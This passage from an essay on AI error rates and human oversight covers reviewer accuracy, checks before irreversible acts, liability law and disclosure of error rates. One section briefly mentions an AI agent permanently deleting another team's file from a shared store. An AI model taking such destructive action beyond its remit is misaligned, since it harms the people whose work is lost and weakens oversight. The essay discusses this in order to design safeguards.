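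Awareness that AI makes mistakes may not be enough anyway. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients, but the doctors knew that AI makes mistakes and were free to ignore the advice.

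Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He worries that the promise of a human overseer makes it easier for governments to adopt bad systems. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

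Reviewers also make mistakes, which matters more as systems improve. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong decisions she sees, but also overturns 1% of the right ones. Suppose 40 people with wrong decisions complain, along with 200 people with right ones.

| | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Errors left | Cost at $20 a review |
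|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 | $0 |
| Review of every decision | 50 | 99 | 149 | $200,000 |
| Review of complaints only | 20 | 2 | 82 | $4,800 |

Reviewing every decision makes this system worse. Reviewing only the decisions that people complain about improves it, at a fortieth of the cost. A complainant may bring a payslip or a doctor's letter that the system never had, so the reviewer will probably catch more than half of the real mistakes. Reviewing every decision would help a poor system, however. If 3,000 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, the reviews would correct 1,500 of them and make only 70 correct decisions wrong.

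A good deployer would therefore give every complainant a human review, and send doubtful cases to staff without waiting for a complaint. It would review everything only if the system were poor or the harm severe. It should also measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Airports test whether baggage screeners notice pictures of fake weapons inserted into X-rays, and a benefits agency could similarly plant wrong recommendations among real ones. This avoids part of the difficulty that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because whoever plants the error knows the right answer.

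### Before an irreversible act

A wrongly refused refund is easy to correct later, but a deleted file or a wrongful arrest is not. Checking such an act beforehand is more valuable than reviewing it afterwards, and it is practical if few acts need a check. If an agent takes a million actions in a month and 5,000 of them permanently delete something, an employee who spends a minute on each deletion could check them all in about 83 hours.

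Someone who approves requests all day will soon start approving them without reading. Making the act reversible is often better than requiring approval. If the shared store had kept deleted files for 30 days, the other team could have recovered its file without anyone spotting the mistake in advance. Similarly, an agency can send a warning 30 days before it stops a payment.

Some acts cannot be reversed, however the system is designed. For remote face recognition, the AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities if the rule would be disproportionate. Two people looking at the same picture may make the same mistake, so the second should not know what the first decided. An officer can also ask for the person's name before doing anything else, which is fair when most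 of the harm from an error falls on a stranger in the street.

### Similar cases and payment

Software repeats its mistakes, so one successful complaint is often evidence of the same error in hundreds of other cases. The deployer should search its records for decisions that share the fault, correct them and tell the people affected. HMRC did this on a large scale when it reinstated about 17,000 Child Benefit cases. The search is usually easy if the deployer has kept good logs, but the refunds may be expensive, which gives the deployer a motive to treat each complaint as a one-off.

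The law does little to make deployers correct past errors. The AI Act requires them to monitor a high-risk system and to suspend it if they have reason to think it dangerous, but does not expressly require them to reopen old decisions. The rights in GDPR Article 22 help only people who invoke them. A duty to reopen old decisions may be the most useful one lawmakers could add, because it would help people who never complain, and no accuracy rate justifies leaving a known error uncorrected.

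Deployers should pay for losses that correcting a decision does not repair. Europeans can claim compensation under the GDPR for harm, including distress, caused by a breach of the regulation, but a decision can be wrong without breaching it. An injury fund or strict liability could cover losses from those decisions.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that ordinary tort law needs only modest changes to deal with AI. One is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable for the resulting harm. He also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI system, such as the owner of a self-driving car, from people who have no say, such as a patient whose hospital uses AI without telling her. A published error rate can help the car's owner decide whether to accept the risk. The patient never had that choice, so she has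 a much stronger claim to compensation.

### Credit reports and Colorado's new law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives American credit agencies a duty in each case. They must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the individual concerned. An agency is not automatically liable for a wrong report, and a good overall record can help show that its procedures were reasonable. But if the person disputes an entry, the agency must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and delete or correct whatever it cannot verify, however good its overall record is.

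In 2011 a Californian car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because TransUnion's credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on a US government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, not dates of birth. Most of its customers' files had no such alert, but that did not rebut the claim that this procedure was careless. A jury found for Ramirez and 8,184 others. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue in federal court, because the others had suffered no concrete harm.

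A 2024 Colorado law would have imposed a wider duty, requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Before it took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law that drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

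The remaining duties mostly concern individual cases. Organisations must tell people about the technology and keep records. A person who gets an adverse decision can correct wrong data about herself and, in some cases, have a human reconsider it. A company also cannot use a contract to make somebody else pay for its own discriminatory use of these tools, according to Holland & Knight (2026). But EPIC, a privacy group, notes that many industries are exempt and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Unlike Ramirez, who could sue TransUnion himself, a Coloradan who never gets her review cannot sue for it.

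Dropping deployers' duty for the system as a whole was a mistake, because an applicant who can correct a wrong income figure still cannot discover that the model gives lower scores to everyone from her neighbourhood.

### Protection in return for disclosure

Other lawmakers have wanted to limit liability for developers who test their systems or disclose how well they work. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, provided the developers publish and update documents describing the model's design, performance and limitations. A developer that acted recklessly or lied would lose the protection. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

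California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, relied on testing instead. Private organisations approved by the state would have certified AI models as safe enough, and certification would have protected developers in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled in the state senate's appropriations committee that May.

The best argument for bills like the RISE Act is that they reward developers for being honest about errors. If every published error rate became evidence for plaintiffs, developers would publish less, and doctors would have less of the information they need to avoid a tool's weak points. The RISE Act would also leave doctors responsible for their own carelessness.

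But it would also guarantee the outcome Selbst feared, because a patient whose tumour no careful doctor could have found could sue neither the doctor nor the developer. The disclosure goes to the doctor, who chose the tool, but the patient bears the loss.

SB 813 would have given developers protection similar to what Medtronic got from federal approval of its catheter, but with private certifiers in place of the FDA. Certifiers have a reason to be lenient if developers can choose and pay them. Certification would work better as evidence of care, which a patient could rebut by showing that the developer ignored reports about cases like hers.

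### Judging the system instead of the post

The strongest case against concentrating on individual errors comes from content moderation. Social media companies remove or restrict millions of posts a day, largely by software. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the Stanford law professor evelyn douek argues that lawmakers wrongly picture this work as a court that applies a rule to one post and then allows an appeal.

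At that scale, she argues, mistakes are inevitable, and the company must choose which kind to make more of. A platform that removes terrorist videos quickly will also remove some news reports about terrorism. The company makes the important decisions, about thresholds, staffing and design, long before a given post appears. Appeals cover only the people who file them, and correcting the decision on one post doesn't change the threshold. She wants regulators to require plans, reports and audits of the whole system, and wants the staff who enforce the rules kept separate from those whose job is to please governments or increase growth.

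Douek is right about how platforms improve, and her argument also applies to benefits and hiring software. The individual tribunal rulings on Robodebt changed nothing for anyone else. But appeals also exist to help the person harmed by an error. A small shop that loses its account in December loses its Christmas sales, and a better threshold next year will not replace them. The case for a full individual procedure is weaker when the loss is a deleted joke.

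The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms both to report error rates and to give users remedies for individual decisions. All but the smallest platforms must publish reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their moderation software. The very largest must break these figures down by EU language, so a company cannot hide bad moderation in Maltese behind good moderation in English. When a platform restricts a user's post, the user is entitled to a statement of reasons, a free appeal that software alone may not decide, and the option of taking the dispute to an independent body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

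Suppose a platform removes ten million posts in a month and 300,000 of the removals (3%) are wrong. Regulators can use the published rate to ask why it is not 2%, which would mean 100,000 fewer wrong removals. People whose posts were wrongly removed do not have to wait for the platform's answer before appealing.

### What a published rate should disclose

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' condition and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that the AI makes up. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such a figure,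 it would either explain what the figure meant and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check it. It also agreed to tell customers about harmful uses and limitations it knew of.

The rate would have been hard to verify even with the best intentions. To be 95% sure that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no such errors. The result would also depend on who decided which errors were severe.

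The settlement's two requirements, a definition and a method, are a good minimum, but a person trying to judge a decision about herself needs more. A published rate should state:

- what counts as an error, how serious it has to be and who decides;
- which cases the testers used, how many, and whether they were harder or easier than real ones, as OpenAI did for its suicide tests;
- which version of the system they tested, and when;
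- how often each kind of output is wrong, so that a flagged person can look up the rate for flags;
- separate figures for groups large enough to measure, and the names of groups too small to measure;
- how many errors the deployer expects in a year at its current volume.

The AI Act requires providers to include some of this in the instructions they give deployers of high-risk systems, but the people affected seldom see those instructions. Deployers are least likely to volunteer the last item. A hospital group that produced two million summaries a year at Pieces' advertised rate could expect up to 20 severe errors. It would then have to plan how its staff would find them and what it would tell the patients.
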